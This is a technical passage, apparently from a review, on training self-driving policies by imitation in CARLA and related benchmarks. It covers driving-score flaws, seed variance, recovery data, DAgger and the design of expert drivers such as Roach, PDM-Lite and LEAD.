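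Peng and colleagues came closer to this in MetaDrive. They saved copies of their expert during training, at the points where it succeeded in 30 and 60 per cent of test drives, and used them as weaker experts for the same learning method. The success rates give a clear scale of expert quality, although a partly trained network probably makes different mistakes from a careless human.

### A driving score worked by hand

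The penalty factor in CARLA's driving score starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a fixed number. In the 2024 rules that Zimmerlin and colleagues give for Leaderboard 2.0, the number is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object and 0.7 for running a red light. The organisers can change these values, so scores are comparable only under the same version of the rules.

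If a car completes 90 per cent of a route but hits another vehicle and later runs a red light, its penalty factor is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and its driving score is 90 × 0.42 = 37.8. The red light lowers the score by 16.2 points, whereas it would have lowered it by 27 without the collision. Because the penalties are multiplied, each further mistake subtracts fewer points from a bad driver's score than from a good one's.

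If the same car had parked halfway along the route, before either infraction, it would have scored 50.

Zimmerlin and colleagues worked out when stopping early pays. Let L be the length of the route in kilometres, x the fraction completed and I the average penalty factor per kilometre. The expected score is roughly

DS(x) ≈ 100 · x · I^(xL)

The completed fraction grows linearly with distance, while the penalty factor shrinks exponentially. Setting the derivative of the score to zero gives a best stopping distance of −1/ln(I) kilometres, regardless of route length. The researchers estimated I = 0.43 for their network, which gives 1.18 km on a route of about 10.3 km. At that length, any policy with I below 0.907 scores higher by stopping early. On a 150 m Bench2Drive route, the threshold falls to about 0.001, so the incentive practically disappears.

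Zimmerlin and colleagues then had their network stop after 1.5 km. Its score on the Town13 routes rose from 0.96 to 5.10 when it had trained on all towns, and from 1.08 to 3.73 when Town13 was new to it, although its driving had not improved. On the competition's secret test routes, no good entry completed more than 18.1 per cent of the distance, and the researchers conclude that all the good entries stopped early, deliberately or in effect. They propose multiplying the completed percentage by I instead of by the accumulated penalty. The score would then rise in proportion to the distance driven, so stopping early would never increase it.

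The flaw is a problem for research on demonstrations because cloning can produce a policy that stops the car for no reason. In recorded driving, a stationary car, for example at a red light, is usually still stationary a moment later, so a policy can learn that a stopped car should stay stopped. Codevilla and colleagues named this the inertia problem and found that it became more common with more data. On empty roads in the new town and weather, their network ran out of time in 4 per cent of attempts after training on 10 hours of driving and in 42 per cent after 100 hours. NoCrash counts these timeouts as failures, but on a long Leaderboard route, a policy that froze after a kilometre could outscore one that made mistakes at the same rate but kept going.

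### Why small differences mislead

In 2019, Codevilla and colleagues trained the same network 12 times on the same demonstrations, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and the order of the training examples. The success rate in dense traffic varied by up to 42 per cent. Starting from a network already trained to classify photographs reduced the variation to 38 per cent in dense traffic, and on empty roads it fell from 23 to 4 per cent. The paper's table labels these figures as variance, but its text describes them as changes in the success rate, so they are only a rough guide. The dense-traffic figures are still large, given that the network succeeded in only 24 per cent of attempts at that task in the new town and weather.

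The seed also changed driving style. One of two otherwise identical networks used more throttle and often hit the car ahead, while the other tended to stop even when there was no danger. If the two had been trained on demonstrations from different drivers, a researcher could easily have attributed these differences to how recklessly or timidly the experts drove.

Published error bars often leave out the variation caused by retraining. The main NoCrash results have margins of 0 to 8 points, but these come from three test runs, which vary because the simulator is not fully repeatable. Holtz and colleagues report 72.7 ± 2.0 per cent success on Bench2Drive for their best model. They use three seeds to allow for randomness in CARLA, so their margin may also omit the effect of retraining. The closest competitor in their comparison scores 72.3 per cent, a difference of about one route out of 220,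 and has no error bar.

Averaging over many short routes can reduce the spread in scores. Zimmerlin and colleagues trained their basic network with three seeds and obtained 85 on the 400 short Town13 routes, with a standard deviation that rounds to zero. On the Leaderboard's long routes, identical agents differed by more than one point. Two versions of Zimmerlin's network, trained on different selections of the same recordings, scored 5.2 and 5.6 on those long routes, a gap too small to show that one selection was better.

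Even three training runs per condition allow only coarse comparisons. Suppose three policies are trained on good demonstrations and three on poor ones, and scores in each group have a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is 2 × √(2/3), or about 1.6 points. With so few runs, the difference has to reach about 4.5 points to pass the usual 5 per cent significance test, so a modest flaw in the demonstrations could easily go unnoticed.

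Reporting only the best run inflates scores. Codevilla and colleagues reported the best of five seeds in their comparison on the original CARLA benchmark. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Petrazzini and Antonelo handle a similar problem more openly by reporting two policies, the one with the highest recent game score during training and the one from the end of training.

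### Faulty labels in Bench2Drive

A benchmark's training data can contain unintended errors. Holtz and colleagues did not use the recordings supplied with Bench2Drive, citing "various known label bugs". They recorded new data with PDM-Lite on routes from an earlier project and kept only the Bench2Drive test routes.

The paper does not describe the bugs or measure their effect. They may be in the expert's actions, which would make them label noise as defined here, or in other labels, such as the boxes that mark nearby vehicles. Holtz and colleagues also used their own arrangement of six cameras, so the new recordings differ from the originals in more than the corrected labels. HiP-AD's success rate of 69 per cent with the original expert suggests that the bugs do not prevent good driving, but they could still make comparisons less reliable, because an experimenter who adds 5 per cent label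 noise to these recordings does not know how much was already there.

### Noise in training and noise at test time

A claim that a policy is robust to noise may refer to flawed training data, noisy observations at test time, or noisy actions at test time. The simple car from the previous section, which steers by −0.5 times its distance from the centre of the lane, shows why the last two need separate tests. With random errors of 0.1 m in its steering, it wanders about 12 cm from the centre, as the shaky expert did, but with errors of the same size in its position readings, it wanders only about 6 cm.

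A policy that corrects more strongly, by −0.9 times the distance, wanders about 9 cm with the noisy readings and 10 cm with the noisy steering. It does better with noisy actions and worse with noisy observations because it reacts more strongly to every reading, including the false ones. A good result on one test is weak evidence of a good result on the other, and neither test measures how the policy would have performed if it had been trained on worse demonstrations.

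Some driving policies are trained without demonstrations, so their robustness to flawed demonstrations can't be measured. *Integrated Decision and Control* (Guan, Ren et al., 2021), for example, used reinforcement learning to train a policy to cross a simulated junction. An engineer could still test that policy with faulty sensors or a loose steering column.

In *Sample-Efficient Behavior Cloning Using General Domain Knowledge*, Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2025) tested noisy actions in CarRacing. They used a language model to turn a human player's written advice into a small program, then set the program's numerical values from recordings of the same player. They compared it with an ordinary neural network that had about 200 times as many adjustable values. Each learner trained on ten drives recorded without added noise, and the researchers added random errors to its actions only after training.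 When the errors had a standard deviation of 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1, the program kept around 65 per cent of its reward, while the network's reward fell much further. The program followed the centre line more closely and the network cut corners, so the same error was more likely to take the network off the track.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the human player made some errors and suggest that the program filtered them out. Without added noise, the program averaged 921.6 points and the player averaged 913.5. Their explanation is plausible because fitting a simple rule averages out random mistakes, but the difference in scores is smaller than the standard deviations of about 10 points, and the researchers never varied the quality of the recordings. Their experiment supports a claim about noisy actions at test time. To measure robustness to flawed demonstrations, they would have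 needed to train the same learners on clean and corrupted copies of the same drives, with several seeds for each, and test them all without added noise.

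## Recovery data: disturbing the expert on purpose

An expert who never leaves the lane provides no examples of how to get back into it. Engineers can create such examples by pushing the car off course while the expert drives, or by constructing disturbed situations from ordinary recordings. In the lane-keeping example, the most favourable kind of noise moved the car but was not recorded in the labels. Every disturbed situation needs a correct action as its label, and the methods differ mainly in where that action comes from.

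### A push on the steering

Codevilla and colleagues added a false, triangular steering signal in CARLA, which rose steadily and then fell. In one of their recordings, the car drifted to the right for about a second before the driver noticed and steered back, until the car recovered about 2.5 seconds after the start. Only the driver's own steering serves as the label, so an image taken near the right edge of the lane is labeled with steering to the left.

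The push has to last for a while, because random pushes that change direction at every step mostly cancel out. Ten independent pushes of 5 cm typically move a car about 16 cm, but ten in the same direction move it 50 cm. Codevilla and colleagues chose temporally correlated noise, which keeps its direction for some time, to imitate the gradual drift of a cloned policy.

Only about 12 minutes of the two hours of recordings contained such pushes, and the driver found those minutes exhausting, but the effect was large. The network reached its goal in 88 per cent of 50 test drives in the training town and 64 per cent in a new town, compared with 56 and 22 per cent for a network trained without the disturbed recordings. Luck with the random seed may have affected these figures, but the disturbed recordings also helped in a test with a one-fifth-scale truck. People had to intervene an average of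 0.67 times per run when the network was trained with them and 8.67 times when it was not.

Both networks had also trained on images from two side cameras, turned 30 degrees from the centre, with the steering labels adjusted to match. Codevilla and colleagues found that this alone did not make the policy robust enough. A side camera shows what a car pointing the wrong way would see at one instant, but it does not record the whole return to the lane, as a disturbed drive does.

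A human driver's labels are not perfect, though. While the push lasts, the driver has to steer against it as well as back towards the centre, so the label is probably a little stronger than the visible offset requires. A scripted expert that calculates its steering from the car's position alone does not have this problem.

### Fitting the noise to the learner

Codevilla and colleagues set the size of the push by hand. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) estimated it from the learner's errors, so that the disturbed expert would visit roughly the situations the learner would later reach.

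The method first records some demonstrations and trains a policy on them. It then compares the policy's actions with the expert's in recorded situations. If e is the difference between the two actions, the average of e·eᵀ is a covariance matrix Σ̂, which describes how large the errors are in each control and how they vary together. The next demonstrations receive random Gaussian noise with covariance

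Σ = α / (T · tr Σ̂) · Σ̂

Here T is the number of steps, tr Σ̂ is the sum of the error variances over all controls, and α is a guess at the finished policy's total squared error in one run. The algorithm then retrains on all the data and can repeat the process.

Suppose a driving policy is typically wrong by 0.02 in steering and 0.10 in acceleration, on scales from −1 to 1. If α is three times the measured error, each variance triples, and the typical disturbances become about 0.035 and 0.17. The expert gets more practice correcting speed than steering because the learner is worse at controlling speed. Laskey and colleagues inflated the error this way for a task with camera images and few demonstrations, because a policy's error on the expert's own path understates its error once it drifts off that path.

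The DART paper's experiments did not include driving. In four simulated walking and running tasks, DART matched DAgger, the main alternative. In the hardest task, DART's noise lowered the expert's reward by only 5 per cent, while the policies that DAgger ran during training earned 80 per cent less than the expert. Untuned noise with a fixed variance of 1 in every control did badly. This shows that a poorly chosen noise level does harm, but it is little evidence about how a sensible fixed level would perform.

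The theory behind DART is also fairly weak. It bounds the effect of covariate shift by T·√(D/2), where T is the number of steps and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the learner's runs differ from the disturbed expert's. Adding noise keeps D finite, whereas without it D is infinite as soon as the learner makes any error. But the loss at each step is at most 1, so the effect can never exceed T, and the bound is informative only when D is below 2.

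DART fits the size of the noise but draws new noise at every step. A policy that turns too little in a bend repeats the same error over many steps, and the triangular push resembles this more closely than DART's noise does. Neither paper compares the two kinds of noise on the same driving task.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, lets the learner make its own mistakes. The algorithm of Ross and colleagues works like this:

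1. The expert drives, and the algorithm trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy drives. In each situation the expert gives the action it would take, but the car follows the policy.
3. The algorithm adds these situations and answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, then keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In an optional variant, the expert controls the car for some of the steps, and its share shrinks each round. This keeps the poor early policies from filling the data with situations that later policies will never reach.

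After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_N + O(1)

As before, u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert then takes over. The error rate ε_N is that of the best single policy, measured over the situations that all N trained policies visited. It may be higher than ordinary cloning's error rate because these situations are messier. For a drive of 200 steps with u = 5, ε_N would have to reach 0.04 for this bound, leaving out the constant, to be as bad as the cloning bound at an error rate of 0.001. The number of rounds that counts as "enough" grows roughly in proportion to uT, which is 1,000 in this example. In practice people run far fewer, so the theorem is more useful for explaining why the method should work than for predicting any particular result.

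The bound is linear only if u stays small, which requires an expert that can recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps. Ross and colleagues point out that u can otherwise grow with the length of the drive, and DAgger is then no better than cloning in the worst case. The theorem guarantees little when the expert gives bad answers off its usual path, although it still holds.

A scripted expert that always steers towards the centre of the nearest lane drives perfectly by itself but can give a learner bad corrections. On a road with lanes 3.5 m wide, if the learner drifts 1.7 m from the centre of its lane towards oncoming traffic, the expert steers back. At 1.8 m the oncoming lane is nearer, so the expert steers into it. A learner that copies this faithfully will complete the lane change. One that can't distinguish 1.7 m from 1.8 m and trains with squared loss will learn the average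 of the two corrections, which is to drive straight along the dividing line. More rounds of DAgger then collect more situations around the line, with the same bad corrections. The expert's own recordings don't reveal the problem because it never strays that far.

Laskey and colleagues note that human experts find it tedious to correct a robot's actions one by one, and that a half-trained policy can put a real machine in dangerous situations. Some later versions of DAgger let the human take the controls instead.

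### Disturbances added to existing recordings

In 2018, Bansal and colleagues created recovery examples without any new driving. ChauffeurNet's input is a drawing of the scene, so they could redraw it with the car in a different place. For each new example, they moved the middle point of a recorded path by up to 0.5 m along each axis and turned the car by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth curve through the original start, the moved point and the original end. The label is the second half of this curve, which leads back to the path the human drove. They discarded curves that were too sharp to drive. They gave each disturbed example a tenth of the weight of a real one so that the policy would not learn to swerve.

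Some of the new paths ran into parked cars or off the road. Bansal and colleagues kept these and added losses that penalise the policy when its predicted position overlaps another road user or leaves the road. Another loss penalises deviations from the shape of the target path, whatever the speed. In the final version, they switched off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples, a technique they called imitation dropout.

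They compared the versions in sets of 20 simulated situations. When the car started off-centre on the approach to a bend, the version trained without disturbed examples never recovered. With those examples, the car recovered in the half of the situations that had lower starting speeds. The final version recovered in all of them. When passing a parked car, all versions without imitation dropout hit it about half the time, including those trained on disturbed examples, while the final version hit it in 10 per cent of cases. Recovery data thus helped the car recover from drift but did little on their own to prevent these collisions, which had another cause. The final version was not better at everything. Behind a slow car, it twice tried to squeeze past and grazed the edge of the road.

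A camera-based policy needs realistic images from places where the car never was. *SIMSCALE* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) produced them by rebuilding the streets from about 100,000 recorded scenes of human driving as three-dimensional models. In simulation, the car left the human's path and drove along another plausible one for four seconds while the other vehicles reacted to it. It could finish up to 2 m to the side of the human's position, up to 20 m ahead or behind, and up to 20 degrees off the human's heading. A pseudo-expert, a program that stood in for the expert, then supplied the next four seconds of driving as the label.

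They compared two pseudo-experts. The recovery-based expert searched about 103,000 recorded human paths for one that would return the car to where the human had been at the end of those four seconds. The planner-based expert was PDM-Closed, a rule-based program that reads exact simulator data and looks for the best path from the new position, regardless of where the human went. They discarded any label whose path broke a traffic rule or led to a crash.

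They then trained three types of policy. LTF predicts one path, DiffusionDrive generates several, and GTRS-Dense scores thousands of ready-made paths and picks the best. They tested the policies on navhard, which comes from the second version of NAVSIM and consists of 244 difficult real scenes and 4,164 synthetic follow-up scenes. Higher scores are better.

| Policy | Real data only | With recovery-based labels | With planner-based labels |
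|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 24.4 | 29.8 | 30.2 |
| DiffusionDrive | 27.5 | 30.4 | 32.6 |
| GTRS-Dense, smaller image network | 38.3 | 43.0 | 46.1 |
| GTRS-Dense, larger image network | 41.9 | 46.4 | 47.7 |

Both kinds of label improved every policy, and the planner-based labels always scored higher overall. For LTF the lead is only 0.4 points, and the scores have no error bars. In the synthetic follow-up scenes alone, LTF did better with recovery-based labels, at 46.3 against 44.8. The planner-based set was also larger, at 237,000 scenes against 147,000. Its size probably doesn't fully explain the lead, because the benefit of recovery-based data levelled off earlier as the researchers added more. Recovery-based labels always lead back to the same human path, so more examples from a scene add little new information.

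Tian and colleagues also trained GTRS-Dense without expert paths in the simulated scenes, using only calculated scores for its candidate paths. The model scored 46.9 with the smaller image network and 48.0 with the larger one, slightly more than with planner-based labels, although another table in the paper gives 45.9 for the smaller network. When the model was trained on real data alone, dropping the expert's paths lowered the score.

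The policies seem to have learned some of the pseudo-expert's faults. PDM-Closed scores only 25.4 out of 100 on one of the benchmark's comfort measures in the follow-up scenes. DiffusionDrive's score on the same measure fell from 72.8 to 31.9 after training on planner-based labels. Tian and colleagues attribute some loss of comfort to the planner's limitations. Recovery-based labels also lowered the score, to 46.8, so PDM-Closed can't be the only cause.

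### When the policy's own states carry no label

DAgger collects both the situations the learner reaches and the correct actions for them. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the two in *Lao Siji*. They adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model that keeps its lane and follows the car ahead but can't turn at junctions. They left its image-processing network unchanged and trained about 5 per cent of its parameters, partly on situations the policy reached while driving in scenes rebuilt from real recordings.

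In most of these situations, the label came from a program with access to the map. It shifted the centre of the route slightly to match where the human had driven, then calculated a smooth path back to it over 2, 2.5 or 3 seconds, using the shortest time that kept sideways acceleration within 4 m/s². It produced no label if the car was more than 5 m or 60 degrees off, if no path met the acceleration limit, or if the path passed closer to an obstacle than the human had. This is a sensible response to DAgger's main weakness, because it leaves out labels that would probably be wrong.

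In other situations, which had no target path, a clearance loss penalised the policy if its planned path came within 0.3 m of a road edge or another road user.

The test had 433 scenes. A policy scored 0 for a scene if it caused a collision, left the road or strayed 4 m from the route. Otherwise, it scored up to 1 depending on its progress.

| Change | Effect on mean score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
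| Add five rounds of training on the policy's own driving | +0.142 | +0.107 to +0.176 |
| Remove the situations with a path from the map teacher | −0.117 | −0.145 to −0.089 |
| Remove human recordings shown from a shifted position | −0.063 | −0.091 to −0.034 |
| Add situations with only the clearance loss, when there is no teacher | +0.111 | +0.070 to +0.154 |
| Imitate the human recordings of the training scenes directly | −0.071 | −0.124 to −0.017 |

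In the fourth row, Gao and colleagues kept those situations in the training data but switched off the clearance loss, which penalizes getting too close to things, and most of the gain disappeared. They conclude that states the policy reaches help only when they come with supervision. The supervision need not be an expert's action, since the clearance loss also worked. But once the teacher's paths were in the data, removing the situations that had no target changed the score by only −0.008, too little to distinguish from chance.

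The loss from imitating the human recordings fits the earlier point about wrong answers. Gao and colleagues explain that, in a place the human never reached, the recording comes from a different position and moment in the traffic. They did not test this explanation separately.

The exact sizes may be unreliable because the researchers used the same 433 scenes to develop the method, and several comparisons rest on one trained network. The final training data contained 273,000 samples with a teacher's path and only 41,000 without, so the table does not show which kind helps more per sample.

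The training also improved only the behavior that the teacher corrected. The map teacher corrected the policy's path but gave no signal to slow down. Over the five rounds, far fewer cars left the road or the route, but the number of scenes in which the car hit something ahead stayed at about 15.

### How much disturbance is too much

A disturbance is too large when the expert can no longer show a good recovery, or when the learner would never get into such a situation. The size of disturbance from which the expert can recover well depends on the car and the road. If a car is parallel to a straight road and 2 m off its line, a smooth return in two seconds needs a peak sideways acceleration of about 2.9 m/s². From 3 m it needs 4.3 m/s², which exceeds Gao and colleagues' limit, so their teacher would allow 2.5 seconds instead. In a bend, cornering uses part of the permitted sideways acceleration.

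In *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels*, Bewley, Rigley and colleagues (2018) disturbed a scripted expert with Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, a random signal that wanders but is always drawn back towards zero. They made the noise as strong as they could while the expert still largely stayed in its lane. The resulting policy drove a real car for more than 3 km on a rural road without intervention. This way of setting the noise suits lane keeping, but it doesn't cover how strongly to disturb a car that is overtaking.

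There is little direct evidence on how strong the disturbance should be. Laskey and colleagues had four people teach a robot to reach a bottle behind other objects. The robot succeeded in 49 per cent of attempts after ordinary cloning, 79 per cent with noise set to three times the learner's measured error, and 72 per cent with noise set to six times. They suggest that the stronger noise may have been too much for the human teachers, but with only four teachers, a seven-point difference could easily be chance. In driving, Codevilla, Bansal and Gao each compared one strength of disturbance with none, so their results show that some disturbance helps but not at what strength it stops helping.

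The amount of disturbed data matters, as does the strength of the disturbance. The driver's disturbed minutes in CARLA and the map teacher's corrections in *Lao Siji* each made up about a tenth of the training data. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, LTF got worse once simulated scenes outnumbered real ones, while DiffusionDrive kept improving. They attribute this to the growing number of correct paths for the same scene, which LTF has to average because it predicts only one.

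## Why an expert that drives well can teach badly

A student policy, which learns from an expert, can reliably copy an action only if its own sensors show the reason for it. For years, CARLA researchers chose experts mostly by how well the experts drove. Nguyen and colleagues recount that this worked at first, because the early experts were poor and improvements in them carried over to the students. Once the experts drove well, most researchers stopped changing them and worked on the students' networks instead, but the students still drove much worse than the experts.

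### From the Autopilot to Roach

CARLA's built-in expert, the Autopilot, follows hand-written rules that use the simulator's internal state. Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021) found in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* that its excessive caution often makes it wait so long at a junction that it misses the green light and then crosses on red.

They built a replacement called Roach, short for "RL coach", which learned to drive by reinforcement learning without demonstrations. Its main input is a top-down picture drawn from exact simulator data, with separate layers for the road, the intended route, lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians, and traffic lights and stop signs. The vehicle and pedestrian layers cover several past moments, so they also show movement. Roach also receives six numbers describing its own car, including its speed and gear.

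With a standard training method, the network learned to stand still, because that earned the most reward. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss for the last 100 steps before a failure. If the car hit something or ran a red light, the term pushes the network towards slowing down in those steps, and if the car got stuck, towards accelerating. Training took about a week on one machine.

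The researchers then trained the same camera-based student twice, once with a tuned Autopilot as the expert and once with Roach. Both students went through five rounds of DAgger. The researchers tested them in busy traffic, in a town and weather that were new to them.

| Driver | Driving score | Red lights run per km | Times stuck per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 79 | 1.93 | 0.18 |
| Student of the Autopilot | 43 | 3.33 | 19.4 |
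| Roach | 96 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Student of Roach, copying actions only | 66 | 1.40 | 2.82 |
| Student of Roach, with richer targets | 88 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

Replacing the Autopilot with Roach as the expert raised the student's driving score by 23 points. Roach scores 17 points higher than the Autopilot, so most of the student's gain matches the difference between the experts. The gap between expert and student narrowed only from 36 points to 30. The student trained on the Autopilot also ran even more red lights than the Autopilot did.

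The 23 points don't isolate the effect of the expert. This version of CARLA drew puddles incorrectly after rain, and the Autopilot's student kept stopping for the reflections. In dense traffic in the training town and weather, that student succeeded in 88 per cent of its attempts and Roach's best student in 86 per cent. In the new town with familiar weather, where the puddle fault did not apply, they succeeded in 32 and 78 per cent. The puddles therefore can't explain the whole difference, but Roach's best student also had richer targets, which could account for some of the rest. The published margins cover repeated tests but not repeated training, and Codevilla and colleagues showed in 2019 that retraining alone can change a network's score considerably.

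In the table's last row, the student learned the probabilities that Roach gave to all actions instead of copying only the most likely one, which raised its driving score from 66 to 79. It then also learned to reproduce 256 numbers from inside Roach's network that summarise the scene, and a change to its own network gave it the navigation command it needed for this. Those two changes raised the score to 88. In all, the student gained 22 points with the same expert, about as much as it had gained from replacing the Autopilot.

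### Experts for CARLA's harder routes

The Autopilot can't handle the long routes and many hazards of Leaderboard 2.0. In *PRIBOOT*, Coelho, Oliveira and colleagues (2024) measured its driving score in Town13 at 0.99. It pulled out of parking spaces into traffic and stopped behind obstacles it should have driven around. The researchers also tried to adapt Roach, but memory leaks crashed the simulator long before it could run the millions of steps that reinforcement learning needs.

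PRIBOOT is an expert that learned to drive by imitating about ten hours of human driving. Its input is a top-down image like Roach's, with emergency vehicles and roadworks in their own colours and arrows for the speed and direction of other road users. It also receives its own speed, the speed limit, a target point, a navigation command and how long it has been standing still, which helps it decide whether to overtake. It scored 18.84 in Town13, but half of the 20 recorded routes were there, so this was not a test in an unfamiliar town.

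PRIBOOT thus learned from demonstrations itself, and they had a familiar flaw: the human drivers rarely left the centre of the lane. Without training images that showed the car shifted and turned, PRIBOOT's score fell to 2.66. Coelho and colleagues left training camera-based students to future work, so their results do not show how well PRIBOOT teaches.

Think2Drive, the expert that produced the recordings supplied with Bench2Drive, was trained by reinforcement learning, as Roach was, but it also used a learned model of how a scene will develop. In the comparison by Holtz and colleagues, policies trained to imitate Think2Drive have driving scores from 42 to 87 on Bench2Drive.

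PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert, drives better. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, report that their own policy beat Think2Drive's published driving score on Bench2Drive but did not reach PDM-Lite's 97. PDM-Lite is also public and easy to modify. Zimmerlin and colleagues describe its six stages:

1. **Path.** A search algorithm turns the sparse target points into a dense path along the lanes. If a coming hazard requires the car to leave its lane, the program shifts that stretch of the path sideways in advance.
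2. **Forecast.** The program predicts where other road users will be over the next two seconds, assuming that each keeps its current steering, throttle and brake.
3. **Target speed.** It picks one road user as the leader and calculates a suitable speed for following it. The formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, comes from traffic research.
4. **Own motion.** A simplified model of the car predicts the space it will occupy at that speed.
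5. **Collision check.** If this space overlaps with another vehicle's forecast position, the program rejects the speed and sets the target to zero.
6. **Controls.** One controller steers towards a point further along the path, and a regression formula converts the current and target speeds into throttle and brake.

A camera-based student cannot reproduce much of the expert program's driving, because the program adjusts its path for a hazard before the hazard exists and checks for collisions using exact positions and speeds.

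On the two-kilometre routes of Longest6 v2, PDM-Lite scores 73 and its student TransFuser++ scores about 23. Gerstenecker and colleagues also trained a policy on PDM-Lite's driving, but gave it exact simulator data instead of camera images, and it scored higher than PDM-Lite on these routes. PDM-Lite's driving is therefore simple enough for a network to learn. Much of the 50-point gap probably comes from having to drive from sensors, although the two students also differ in network and training data. On Bench2Drive and the long Town13 routes, even the student with exact simulator data scored below PDM-Lite.

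### Braking for a hidden pedestrian

By default, PDM-Lite slows down for a pedestrian who is about to step into the road, even one still behind a parked vehicle. Zimmerlin and colleagues adjusted the speed formula so that the expert brakes later and harder, stopping about 4 m from a pedestrian who is by then in plain view. Students trained on the new recordings hit pedestrians about a quarter as often, although the expert's own rate of pedestrian collisions did not change.

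The early braking makes a poor demonstration, even though most driving instructors would prefer it. Suppose that a pedestrian is about to emerge from behind one parked van in 20, and the expert brakes only for that one. If all 20 vans look alike on camera, the student can at best learn that the expert brakes for 5 per cent of them, so it will usually drive on. When the pedestrian appears, the student is close and still at full speed. The expert had always slowed down by then, so the recordings contain no emergency stop to copy.

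Zimmerlin and colleagues describe a failure of this kind at night. A pedestrian was barely visible until the headlights reached her a few frames before the collision, and the student did not react in time. They think the expert would have braked earlier, so the student had not learned to brake in that situation.

Later braking helps with both problems. The expert now brakes when the reason for braking is visible in the image, and the recordings include hard stops at short range. A car at 30 km/h needs a deceleration of about 1.2 m/s² to stop within 30 m and about 3.5 m/s² to stop within 10 m. Since the adjustment changed both the timing and the force of the braking, the experiment can't separate their effects. The paper also reports the fourfold reduction without the collision counts, so its precision is unclear.

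### LEAD, an expert with fewer privileges

Nguyen and colleagues applied the same idea to the whole expert. They changed PDM-Lite's inputs and rules so that a student could better follow its decisions, and called the result LEAD.

They made three changes to reduce the expert's advantage in visibility:

- LEAD ignores moving road users outside the student's camera view. Whether a road user counts as visible also depends on its size, the weather and the time of day.
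- It considers only traffic lights that are within the camera's view.
- It drives no faster than the speed limit or the typical speed of nearby traffic, whichever is lower. The student isn't told the limit and only sometimes sees a sign, but it can see how fast other cars are going.

Three more changes allow for the student's uncertainty about what it sees:

- LEAD brakes for visible hazards nearby, even if it predicts no collision.
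- It slows down at night and in heavy rain.
- When it turns across oncoming traffic, it treats the oncoming vehicles as larger than they are and so leaves a wider margin.

The researchers then trained TransFuser++ on LEAD's driving, with the same amount of data and the same town coverage as the PDM-Lite recordings. The driving score rose from 22.51 ± 4.42 to 34.05 ± 1.50 on Longest6 v2 and from 83.56 ± 0.32 to 84.94 ± 0.50 on Bench2Drive. The network was the same, so the gains must come from the new recordings unless chance played a large part. On Longest6 v2, the gain of 11.54 points is more than twice the larger of the two ± margins.

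The changes barely affected the expert's own driving score. PDM-Lite and LEAD both scored 73 on Longest6 v2, and on Bench2Drive PDM-Lite scored 97.0 and LEAD 96.8. But LEAD completed 93 per cent of the distance on Longest6 v2, while PDM-Lite completed all of it, so LEAD must have lost less of its score to infractions. On Bench2Drive, the share of routes finished without an infraction rose from 92.3 per cent with PDM-Lite to 96.6 per cent with LEAD.

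The student may have improved either because LEAD's actions are easier to predict from camera images, as Nguyen and colleagues argue, or because it copied a more careful driver. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, because it introduced all six changes at once. One test would be to train a student with exact simulator data, like that of Gerstenecker and colleagues, on both sets of recordings. Such a student can already see the hidden road users, so if it also drove better after learning from LEAD, greater caution would be the likelier cause.

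In both LEAD and the adjusted PDM-Lite of Zimmerlin and colleagues, the expert brakes for something the student can see, although one brakes more readily and the other brakes later.

### How the best student reached 95

Nguyen and colleagues also report a driving score of 95 on Bench2Drive, but most of the improvement came from other changes. The remaining difference between the student and the expert was in route information. The student sees only one target point at a time, and in Leaderboard 2.0 these points can be up to 200 m apart. Nguyen and colleagues addressed this by changing the student instead of the expert.

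Two failures persisted even in clear weather and light traffic. If the target point was far away or in an unusual place, such as behind the car in a roundabout, the model failed to predict a usable path. If the target point was in the next lane, the car steered hard towards it regardless of traffic.

The researchers traced part of the problem to a small path-refining component at the end of the network. It started from the target point and had little capacity for information about the scene, so the target point dominated the steering. The speed prediction did not use the target point, so when the car was off its route, it could steer sharply at a speed that did not suit the turn. The researchers removed this component and fed the target point in earlier, alongside the information about the scene. They then gave the student the previous and next target points as well, and called the new network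 TransFuser v6.

| Student | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ with PDM-Lite data | 22.51 | 83.56 |
| Same network with LEAD data | 34.05 | 84.94 |
| Refining component removed | 40.70 | 87.26 |
| Three target points instead of one | 42.13 | 89.29 |
| Best version, with more data and more sensors | 62 | 95.2 |

The best version trained on 73 hours of more varied driving instead of 40 hours, and used three cameras, a laser scanner and radar. Changing the expert accounts for about 29 per cent of the total gain on Longest6 v2 and 12 per cent on Bench2Drive. These shares depend on the order of the steps, because better recordings might improve the final network by a larger or smaller amount.

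More route information does not always help. When Zimmerlin and colleagues earlier gave TransFuser++ a second target point, it scored 82 on their short Town13 routes, compared with 85 for the basic version. The second point may not have helped because that network still had the old refining component.

Earlier models tended to snap back towards target points, which accidentally helped them stay on their routes. The new student does this less strongly and leaves its route more often. Nguyen and colleagues note that it struggles to return after a large deviation because its training data contain only driving on the route and slightly shifted views of it. They suggest DAgger or reinforcement learning as a remedy.

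Learned policies still struggle in unfamiliar towns, even with a more suitable expert. On the long Town13 routes, TransFuser v6 scored 2.65 when it had not trained in that town and 5.01 when it had. PDM-Lite scored 36.30 in the same comparison. Zimmerlin and colleagues had measured 40.20 for PDM-Lite on these routes, so even an expert's score can differ by several points between papers.

### Do better experts make better students?

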